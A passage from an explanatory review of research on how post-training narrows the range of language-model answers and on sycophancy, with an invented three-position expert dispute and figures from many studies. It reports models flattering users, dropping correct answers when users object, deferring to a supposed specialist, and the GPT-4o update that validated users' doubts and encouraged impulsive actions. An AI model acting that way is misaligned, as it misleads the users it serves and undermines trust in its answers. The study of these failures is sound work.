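Developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers before any reward training. This stage uses cross-entropy again, so it moves the model towards the mix of positions in the examples. If 95 of every 100 relevant examples gave B and five gave C, fine-tuning would pull the model towards a 95/5 split, even though no rater had expressed a preference. The second stage is often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may follow.

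Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers. Two groups of versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same three post-training stages with different data. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

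| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

All the changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost much more in DPO. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and so had to restore variety that was already lost. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think.

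These results may explain why researchers have blamed different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a finding by Liu that fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In the same work, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. That pattern resembles Instruct more than Think. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that answers can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

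Think's largest losses were on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%), a collection of prompts that tests whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics. Of the 15 sets, PRISM is the closest to a dispute among experts. Think's answers there still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, though the researchers can't tell whether the model was keeping several stances or just being inconsistent. They also say their measures can't show which perspectives have disappeared. A model that dropped C but varied its account of B could score better than one that kept all three positions but always worded them the same way.

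Turning off the model's reasoning before it answered did not restore the variety, and accuracy fell on the harder tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the trained parameters rather than the reasoning format.

### What the narrowing looks like in practice

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with human writing that had probably been in their training data. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books, asked models to review the same books, and used a classifier to score each review from negative (0) to positive (1). The human reviews averaged above 0.95 for 2.8% of books. The Llama 2 base model's reviews did so for 5.9% of books, compared with 44.7% for a version fine-tuned on example conversations, 82.1% for a version trained with RLHF, and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

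GPT-4 praised even the books that had mostly negative human reviews. Simply exaggerating the most common opinion, as low-temperature sampling does, would have made its reviews of those books more negative than the human ones. A preference for pleasant answers, learned in post-training, is a better explanation, and the small difference between the base model and the human reviews supports it. The sizes of the individual steps are less certain, because different organisations built the two post-trained versions of Llama 2 with different data.

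With expert views, the worry is that reward training could favour a position for reasons other than its popularity or the evidence for it. If raters like reassuring answers and A is the reassuring view, reward training could lift A back above B even though the quality filter had removed most of A's documents. We can't tell from book reviews whether this happens in factual disputes, where raters may also penalise errors.

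Asking the RLHF model to write as various named people reduced its share of very positive books from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. Raising the temperature helped only a little, and at 1.5, with no limit on unlikely tokens, only about half of the model's reviews were coherent enough to use. In the invented case, a temperature of $T=2$ would raise the rewarded model's share for C from 2.6% to 11.8%, almost back to its original value. This remedy is harder to apply to real answers because a higher temperature also makes every misspelling and irrelevant word more likely, and a long answer has hundreds of places where one could appear.

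Sometimes the gap is too large for temperature to close. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that asked models to choose evenly among several options. In more than 94% of calls, the models gave the same option. For some prompts, the difference in log-probability between options was more than 14, making one over a million times as likely as another. At $T=2$ it would still be about 1,100 times as likely. The result shows that post-trained models can be far more concentrated than the 91% in the invented case, though choosing evenly among arbitrary options is an odd task, and models may treat the arguments in a dispute differently.

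More randomness also differs from more points of view. A panel in which each expert consistently holds one position differs from a single expert who changes position every day, even if both produce 75% B and 25% C. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) separated these two kinds of variation. In earlier research, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Two choices by the same person were generally closer than choices by different people, so people had different associations and weren't just guessing.

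Murthy and colleagues repeated the test with ten open models. They simulated 150 people per model, either by raising the temperature or by describing a person in the prompt. They also asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and estimated how many distinct understandings of each animal or politician existed in the population. No model came close to human diversity on these tests. Models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than counterparts without that training. Most of those counterparts had already been instruction-tuned, so the study mainly isolates the effect of the later preference training.

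All ten models are now old and had about 7 billion parameters, and associating words with colours requires no expertise. The distinction still matters for C, because a scholar who holds C will usually reject some of B's assumptions and interpret related evidence differently. If a model gives C in one answer out of eight but then uses B's assumptions to answer a follow-up question, it has matched C's share without representing the school of thought behind it.

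### When narrowing makes answers better

Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) that the apparent drop in diversity after post-training is largely due to quality control, the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested a similar idea on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among the correct answers only. They found that quality control explained nearly all of the loss on some tasks and rather little on others. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost variety was a real narrowing among correct programs. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics and 83% in following detailed instructions.

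Wu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in code. Programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission and generally ran faster, but the correct ones used a narrower range of algorithms. Few people asking for a working program would give up that correctness for more variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an informal commentary on the website gwern.net, suggests that the problem persists because each answer looks better on its own and the loss is visible only across many answers.

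Sharpening can make a model more accurate than anyone who contributed to its training data, which researchers call transcendence. Suppose many experts each answer questions correctly 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over four wrong answers. A model that reproduces their mixture is right 60% of the time. At $T=0.5$ it is right $0.36/(0.36+4\times 0.01) = 90\%$ of the time, and at $T=0$ it is always right. Choosing the answer with the most support removes the experts' errors because those errors differ across people and questions.

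Majority voting works well when experts are usually right and err independently, but it fails when most of them share a mistake. If each of 11 experts independently has a 75% chance of being right, the majority is right 96.6% of the time. But if three quarters of a field share the same mistake, the majority of 11 randomly chosen members is right only 3.4% of the time, because each has a 75% chance of being wrong. If C is correct in the invented case, low-temperature sampling similarly makes the right answer less likely to appear.

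For a single short answer, following the majority is still usually the better policy. Suppose experts always split 75/25 and the majority is right on nine questions out of ten. A model that always gives the majority view is right 90% of the time, while one that answers in proportion to expert support is right only 70% of the time. But when the majority is wrong, the first model gives everyone the wrong answer, while the second gives a quarter of its users the right one. Those correct answers matter most to researchers, who may be looking for questions on which their field is wrong.

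Karouzos and colleagues found both effects in real models. On school mathematics, the base model was 24 points more accurate when they took the most common of 16 answers than when they built a single answer from the most likely token at each step. This also confirms that choosing likely tokens is a poor substitute for voting on finished answers. The Think model gained only 0.4 points from voting, because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, since the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test. In most of those errors, a popular belief displaces an expert one, as when A beats B. The experiment doesn't include cases in which most experts are wrong.

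Answers can also become more similar without losing positions. Lake and colleagues find that post-trained models write longer answers, each covering information that the base model spread over several. This can help a minority position reach more readers. Among 1,000 users of the ideal base model, about 122 would read an answer that states C, and the rest would not see it. If a post-trained model always recommended B but explained C in one clear paragraph, the answers would be almost identical, but all 1,000 users would learn that C exists.

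## When the answer follows the user instead of the evidence

Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit the user's apparent view when the user has given no new evidence, so sycophantic answers differ from one user to the next. People sometimes also use the word for generic answers, which are the same for every user. In the invented case, a model trained to favour B, the majority expert view, is giving generic answers, because it gives B 91.3% of the time, whoever is asking. GPT-4's uniformly positive book reviews were flattering but also generic, because no user had given an opinion for the model to follow.

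### A test that separates the two

One can tell these failures apart by asking the same question many times and changing only the user's stated view or credentials. The test measures how often two answers take different positions, and compares the rate for pairs of users who share a view with the rate for pairs who disagree. The table gives both rates for three imaginary models, with equal numbers of users stating A (the popular view), B, and C (the minority expert view).

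| Model | Answers differ, users share a view | Answers differ, users disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives B | 0% | 0% |
| Draws from the 29.3/58.5/12.2 mixture | 56% | 56% |
| Always repeats the user's view | 0% | 100% |

The model that always gives B is generic, and the one that repeats the user's view is sycophantic. Each has only one of these faults. The model that draws from the mixture has neither, although its answers vary a lot. A model can have both if it gives B to everyone who asks without stating a view but switches to C when a user claims to believe C.

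Ordinary randomness can look like the influence of the user unless researchers also measure how often the answer changes when the user stays the same. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model plays the user in a free conversation with the model under test, and another judges the result. When the developers repeated 300 set-ups with eight different models as the user, the verdicts for any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Repeating a conversation with the same model as the user gave the same verdict only 79.1% of the time, so changing the model that played the user added only about six points of disagreement. The simulated users' beliefs did not differ, so these figures measure noise rather than sycophancy.

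A gap between the two rates counts as sycophancy only if the answers move towards the user's view, and some models move away from it. The comparison should also be between the positions the answers take rather than their wording, since a physicist and a schoolchild may reasonably get different explanations of the same view.

### Why a model might follow the user

The wording of a prompt changes how much weight a model gives each view, so a user who states a view can make the model more likely to express it, even if nobody has trained the model to please people. For example, if a forum post argues for C, some of the replies below it will probably agree.

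Preference training can reward a model for agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four writing tasks. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgements were probably part of the cause.

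In the invented case, suppose the 0.2 reward bonus that B received earlier goes instead to whichever position the user holds, and the penalty $\beta$ stays at 0.1.

| User's stated view | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 58.5% | 12.2% |
| A | 75.4% | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| B | 6.2% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
| C | 16.5% | 32.9% | 50.6% |

Users who hold B get the same answers they would get from a model rewarded for B, so only people who hold A or C can detect the difference. The answers two users get now differ 39% of the time when the users share a view and 74% of the time when they don't.

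Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. In the simple case of a fixed bonus $r$ for agreeing, if a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the share after training is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{r/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{r/\beta}}$$

The change, $p'-p$, is a multiple of $p(1-p)$, so training amplifies agreement most easily when the starting model's probability is split between positions. With the numbers above, C's share rises from 12.2% to 50.6%, but a view that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model confident in its knowledge is largely protected from this effect. But with $\beta$ at 0.01, the bonus multiplies the weight of agreement by almost 500 million, and even the 0.1% view rises to nearly 100%.

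Researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On these prompts, picking the best-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the increase grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

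Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts points for agreeing with a user's false belief, but they did not test it by training a model. It would be hard to apply to an ongoing expert dispute, because someone first has to decide which beliefs are false, and nobody can yet be certain which of B and C is false.

Raters may favour agreement with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

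### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

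The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

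OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

OpenAI's explanation is useful evidence that changes in post-training can make a deployed model more sycophantic, because the company could compare successive versions of its own product. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements that isolate the effect of each change. Much of the behaviour it describes also concerns emotional support and praise, and a model could become more flattering without changing its position on a scientific question.

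### Whether averaging is enough

Sycophancy more plausibly comes from a model learning a mixture of positions, with the prompt affecting which one it gives, than from training blending the corpus into one position. A single blended position would be the same for every user. One way to test the mixture explanation is to look for sycophancy in base models, before any post-training.

Earlier studies of sycophancy in base models disagreed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers measured two behaviours under one name. Some put a claim in the prompt before the model answered, while others objected to an answer the model had already given. Yao and colleagues tested both on 13 versions of open models from five families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions.

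They also separated a claim's influence from the model's initial certainty. The *gap* is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one a user suggests. The *push* is how much of that gap the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In the invented case, the gap between B and C is $\ln 4.8$, or 1.57, in the ideal base model, and 3.57 after reward training for B. A push of 2 towards C would make C the base model's most likely answer but leave B well ahead in the trained model. The trained model would look less sycophantic, even though the user's claim had influenced both models equally. A test that counts only changed answers can therefore miss sycophancy because of narrowing.

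Every base model's answers shifted toward claims in the prompt. Much of this shift came from seeing a letter, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B. But the effect also depended on the speaker, and post-training mostly preserved the order of influence. In ten comparisons between claims, such as a professor's against an unreliable stranger's, the base and released versions agreed on which had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who only stated one.

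Stating an answer as the user's own opinion typically pushed base models about one unit further toward it than merely mentioning it. That would raise C's share of the answers that give either B or C from 17% to 36%. Post-training increased this extra push to between two and four units in three of the five families, which would put C's share between 61% and 92%. The extra push stayed about the same in the two families built on Llama 3.1.

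The second behaviour, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, was mostly new after post-training. After the models answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Released models then dropped more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where they had been least certain, and 6 to 52% even on the fifth where they had been most certain. The base models, tested in the same chat format, mostly kept their answers.

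When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched about as often when they were certain of their answer as when they were not, but the released version of Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its most certain answers, less often than its base model did.

A mixture can therefore explain a modest shift towards whatever the user has just claimed. It doesn't explain why a model gives up an answer when the user offers neither a reason nor an alternative. If models had learned to do this from typical conversations on the web, the base models should have done it too. This behaviour needs a separate cause in post-training, which may not be preference rewards. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was worst after fine-tuning on example answers, and later preference training reduced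 it. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased at every stage.

The two explanations also work together, because a reward for agreement can only amplify agreeing answers that the model already gives, and a mixture supplies some. It is uncertain how far these results extend to open disputes. The models mostly had 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered with a single letter and did not reason first. If a user objects to answer B without giving a reason, on a question where experts disagree, the model might switch to C, fall back on "opinions differ", or keep its answer.

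### Users who doubt settled science

A common worry about sycophancy is that models will give sceptical users false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The study kept each question fixed and added a neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical remark from the user. Three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced 135,000 answers.

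In single exchanges about climate change, none of the models presented a false balance. When users expressed strong scepticism, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus about three times as often. Qwen used them moderately more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral's rate barely changed. Users' concern about the issue had almost no effect on any model, so scepticism itself seems to have caused the change. The size of the change depends on the measure, though. A judge model comparing pairs of Llama's answers rated the one given to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of cases (chance would be 50%), but scores on a scale from 0 to 3 hardly changed.

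Cheon then looked for an explanation in the models' activations. Linear probes distinguished neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. A more flexible, non-linear probe did worse in Mistral, at 46%. Cheon concludes that Mistral appeared robust because it largely failed to register the scepticism, which is the "wrong reason" in the paper's title.

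The probes give only limited support for this. The reported error ranges correspond to about 50 test cases per model. Mistral's 72% is still clearly better than chance, so the model encoded some information about the user's stance. Perfect separation in the other two models shows only that they could detect a sceptical remark, not that detecting it made them more assertive.

Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers copy a model's internal values from one run into another and check whether the second run's behaviour changes to match the first. Cheon copied values from Llama's neutral runs into its strongly sceptical ones. This restored the neutral behaviour in half the items, and in 83% of those where the two runs had differed. But the effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.39$), and Cheon had no working positive control, so the cause of Llama's reaction is still unknown.

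As a user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama stated basic facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly, Qwen became less firm overall, and Mistral became more assertive. After a single sceptical remark about vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker, but Qwen's did not. The multi-turn results rest on only a few items per condition.

These results are compatible with the high rates of capitulation on multiple-choice questions. Cheon's users mostly expressed doubt before the model answered, and the scientific consensus on all three topics is strong and widely discussed. Models probably start out giving the sceptical answer a very low probability, which leaves little for a reward to amplify. Their developers may also have trained them specifically to resist these myths.

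When experts disagree, Llama's reaction could itself be a fault. A user who questions view B because of the evidence for view C might get a firmer statement of B, as if C were a myth. Cheon's topics involve popular doubt about an expert consensus, so they don't show whether a model would treat a serious minority position differently.

### Disagreement from a supposed expert

A model's deference may depend on the credentials of whoever disagrees with it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After answering, a model was either asked to reconsider on its own, told that another assistant disagreed, or told that an assistant specialising in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave only the opposite answer. Reconsidering alone provided a baseline for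 how often answers change at random.

All five models became less accurate after the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the dissenter was labeled a specialist and 10.0% when the dissenter was anonymous. But Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often with the label, and as a result was more accurate than with an anonymous dissenter.

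Changing an answer isn't necessarily bad, since the first one may be wrong. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are correct, and the model changes a fraction $h$ of its correct answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, then its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,b-a\,h$$

Accuracy improves only if $b/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. When the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8%, corrected 70.0% of its errors and abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, so it gained 5.7 percentage points from corrections but lost 25.4 from abandoned answers.

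In the cleanest comparison, the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave identical arguments, but the specialist label still increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three commercial models. In four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points, too small to be clear in most of them individually. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models, hardly ever reversed its bare answers and was the only model to pass the break-even ratio, though Tang and Lin tested it on fewer questions.

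The design makes deference look worse than it would be with real experts. The supposed specialist always contradicted the model, so when a model was right 90% of the time, the specialist was wrong 90% of the time. The model couldn't know this, but it could check the excerpt. Without an excerpt to check, some deference to a qualified person would be sensible, but this experiment can't show how much. The specialist was also another assistant rather than the user, so the study measures behavior closely related to sycophancy.

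### Neutral answers from partisan judges

A model's position can also change with its task, even when no user has stated a view. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Five models answered the questions, judged essays written for each side, and debated both sides with another copy of the same model as judge.

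The models were most neutral when giving their own answers and rarely declared a tie when comparing two essays. On unsolved scientific problems, the share of neutral verdicts on essays was 78 to 95 percentage points lower than the share of neutral answers. After a debate, the share of neutral verdicts was 28 to 85 points lower. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie, which suggests that judges have their own tendencies when deciding a dispute.

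The neutral answers depended partly on the prompt offering neutrality as an option. Without it, GPT-4o often picked a side. A low rate of ties doesn't necessarily show bias, because one essay may be better than the other, and a judge that chose each side half the time would reflect a divided public quite well. But where Radharapu and colleagues had human answers, the judges with the most consistent preferences matched the human split least well. The benchmark also treats the historical existence of Adam and Eve as a question without consensus, so some neutral answers could be false balance.

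This matters for minority views because developers increasingly use models as judges to supply the preferences used to train other models. Suppose a judge prefers B to C in nine comparisons out of ten. With $\beta$ at 1, a model trained on its ratings gives C in 2.3% of the answers that state either view, compared with 6.5% when the ratings come from experts who split 75/25. The judge could produce this result even if it gives a balanced account of B and C whenever a user asks.

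## Measuring how far answers have been narrowed

In the invented case we know which position each answer takes, so any narrowing is easy to see. Real answers run to several paragraphs and contain dozens of claims. To measure narrowing in them, researchers have to decide whether to count claims, examples, arguments or topics, and what to compare the result with. Differences in those two decisions explain much of the disagreement about whether language models are becoming narrower.

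### Counting distinct claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs. The study covers 27 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, including several generations of the open Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as free speech, nuclear weapons and the French Revolution. This produced 1.7 million responses. Another language model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million claims.

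Next, software grouped the claims that mean the same thing. It put two claims together only if each entailed the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not the reverse, so these count as two claims. To save computing time, the software compared each claim only with the six most similar claims it had already processed.

Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much importance as one that appears a thousand times. Wright and colleagues instead use Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

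$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, and the expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy. The result, called the effective number, is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy, so four equally common claims give 4. The same formula works for positions. In the invented case, the ideal base model gives A (the popular view) in 29.3% of its answers, B (the majority expert view) in 58.5% and C (the minority expert view) in 12.2%, which makes 2.5 effective positions. Training that rewards B changes these shares to 6.2%, 91.3% and 2.6% and reduces the effective number to 1.4.

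The effective number also depends on how much text the researchers sample. Rare claims take a long time to turn up, so a sample from a very diverse model misses more of what the model can produce than an equally large sample from a repetitive one. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimate each sample's coverage, which is the share of the model's total output that belongs to groups already found:

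$$V=1-\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{n\,\bigl((n-1)\,s+2d\bigr)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims in the sample, $s$ is the number of groups that appear once, and $d$ is the number that appear twice. Many groups appearing only once suggests that many more claims have yet to be sampled. In a sample of 1,000 claims, if 200 groups appear once and 100 appear twice, coverage is about 80%. If 50 appear once and 25 appear twice, it is about 95%. The researchers then apply rarefaction, randomly discarding claims from the better-covered samples until all samples have the same coverage.

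By this measure, diversity rose over time in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. But the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more than GPT-5. The real gap is probably larger, because the search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples.

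Retrieval, which gave models paragraphs from the top 20 search results, added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. The benefit was greater for countries whose topics had more diverse search results. Larger models gave less diverse answers. Models with up to 8 billion parameters produced about 219 effective claims more than medium-sized models, and those with at least 27 billion produced about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and therefore repeat the same facts whenever a topic comes up.

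Errors could also explain part of the difference between small and large models. The method doesn't check whether claims are true, so every new mistake counts as a new claim, and small models generally make more mistakes. Errors are less likely to explain the rise over time, since newer models tend to be more accurate. But if newer models give more specific dates and figures, the strict test for equivalent claims would count the extra detail as diversity.

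For expert disputes, a bigger problem is that a count of distinct claims doesn't show how many positions are represented. An essay can defend B with fifty different facts. A model that could produce all of those facts but could no longer describe C could score higher than one that briefly explained all three views. The rise in claim diversity is good evidence that recent models give more varied information, but little evidence about whether they still represent C.

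### What a model gives by default and what it can give

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures how much of a given set of valid answers a model covers, so errors add nothing to the score. If a panel of experts accepted B and C as valid but not A, including A would not raise a model's score.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. In one task, the models named or wrote about a well-known member of one of six professions, with Wikipedia's lists as the main set of valid answers. In the other, the models proved nine mathematical statements, each with several known proofs.

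The researchers define accessible diversity as the range of valid answers that appear when people repeat an ordinary prompt, and latent diversity as the range that appears under deliberate probing. To probe a model, they start a new conversation each time, list every name it has already given and ask for someone else. In ten responses, the models gave an average of 2.9 different valid names by default and 7.8 under probing. Asking "Can you suggest a different person?" within one conversation produced 8.2. Much of the narrowness therefore came from which names the models gave first, and an ordinary follow-up question was enough to bring out others.

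With 100 responses, the accessible number was sometimes only 1% of the latent number. All 100 of Llama 4's short articles on a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Varying Gemini 3's temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 changed the prose but hardly affected the choice of person.

In the invented case, ten ordinary answers from the ideal base model would include 2.7 of the three positions on average, and ten from the reward-trained model would include 1.7. If someone kept asking for a position not yet given, either model could produce all three in three answers. A large gap between the number of positions in default answers and the number found by probing would show that the reward-trained model can still produce C but seldom does unless asked for another position.

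Probing gives only an approximate upper limit because it works only if the model obeys a growing list of exclusions. When asked for stories about poets, GPT-4o gave 21 valid names by default but only one under probing. A low latent score can therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge.

The coverage figures also sound worse than they are. All ten models together named only 2 to 24% of the people on the Wikipedia lists, but the list of composers has 4,983 names, and few people would call all of them well known. An expert dispute with three or four serious positions would be a fairer test, since we can reasonably expect a set of answers to include every position.

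### Comparing essays by people and models

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared models with human writers. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, in which the newspaper invited several people to answer the same question. They put those questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged how much each pair of arguments in a debate overlapped.

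An argument is unique if no other argument in the same group substantially overlaps with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers work out the rate for equally large samples of $m$ arguments from each group:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left.\binom{N-1-k_i}{m-1}\right/\binom{N-1}{m-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of arguments in the group, and $k_i$ is the number of other arguments that match argument $i$. Each term in the sum is the probability that a random sample of $m$ arguments, including $i$, contains none of the arguments that match $i$. Suppose a group has six essays for B, three for A and one for C. Only the C essay is unique among all ten, so the rate is 10%. In random samples of five, the rate averages 19%, mainly because some samples include only one of the A essays.

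Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models but only two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene while giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Other human writers discussed religious purification, cultural differences and how advertisers exploit social anxiety.

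The gap was also large in longer essays from *Boston Review* forums, where 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of model arguments. It remained in the six most recent forums (84.0% versus 35.6%). Some of these appeared after certain models' training data ended, so memorisation of the discussions is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

The researchers calculated the 3.4% figure by reducing each model's essays on a question to one representative argument and comparing the five representatives, so it doesn't describe individual model essays. They did not reduce the human essays this way. If each of five copies of the ideal base model were represented by its most common position, all five representatives would be B and none would be unique. In samples of five individual answers from that model, about 16% would be unique.

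The human baseline is also unusually diverse. Newspaper editors presumably invite people who will say different things, so their contributors probably repeat each other less than a random group of qualified people would. A panel split 75/25 between B and C would score only about 8% in samples of five. The 65.3% is therefore a poor target for answers about expert opinion, though it is a reasonable benchmark for a lively opinion page.

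Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT-5.5 and 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet a typical model still found only about half the distinct human arguments. Roughly 40 to 52% of the models' arguments matched nothing the human writers had said.

Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers but only 67.8% of those made by one. This is fairly close to a test of minority coverage, although an argument made by one writer in a newspaper debate may have no expert support, and the arguments the models missed were often narrower or more personal than those they found.

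The study also offers a possible explanation for the narrowing. Six automated evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, compared essays that made shared arguments with essays that made unique ones. All six favoured the shared arguments, although one evaluator's preference was too small to be clear among human-written essays. This resembles the preference for familiar text that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings.

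### Similarity between whole answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared whole responses without splitting them into claims. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of lists, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The main analysis used 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Many of the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some responses from different developers' models shared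 whole phrases.

These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Responses paired at random scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, whereas any two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

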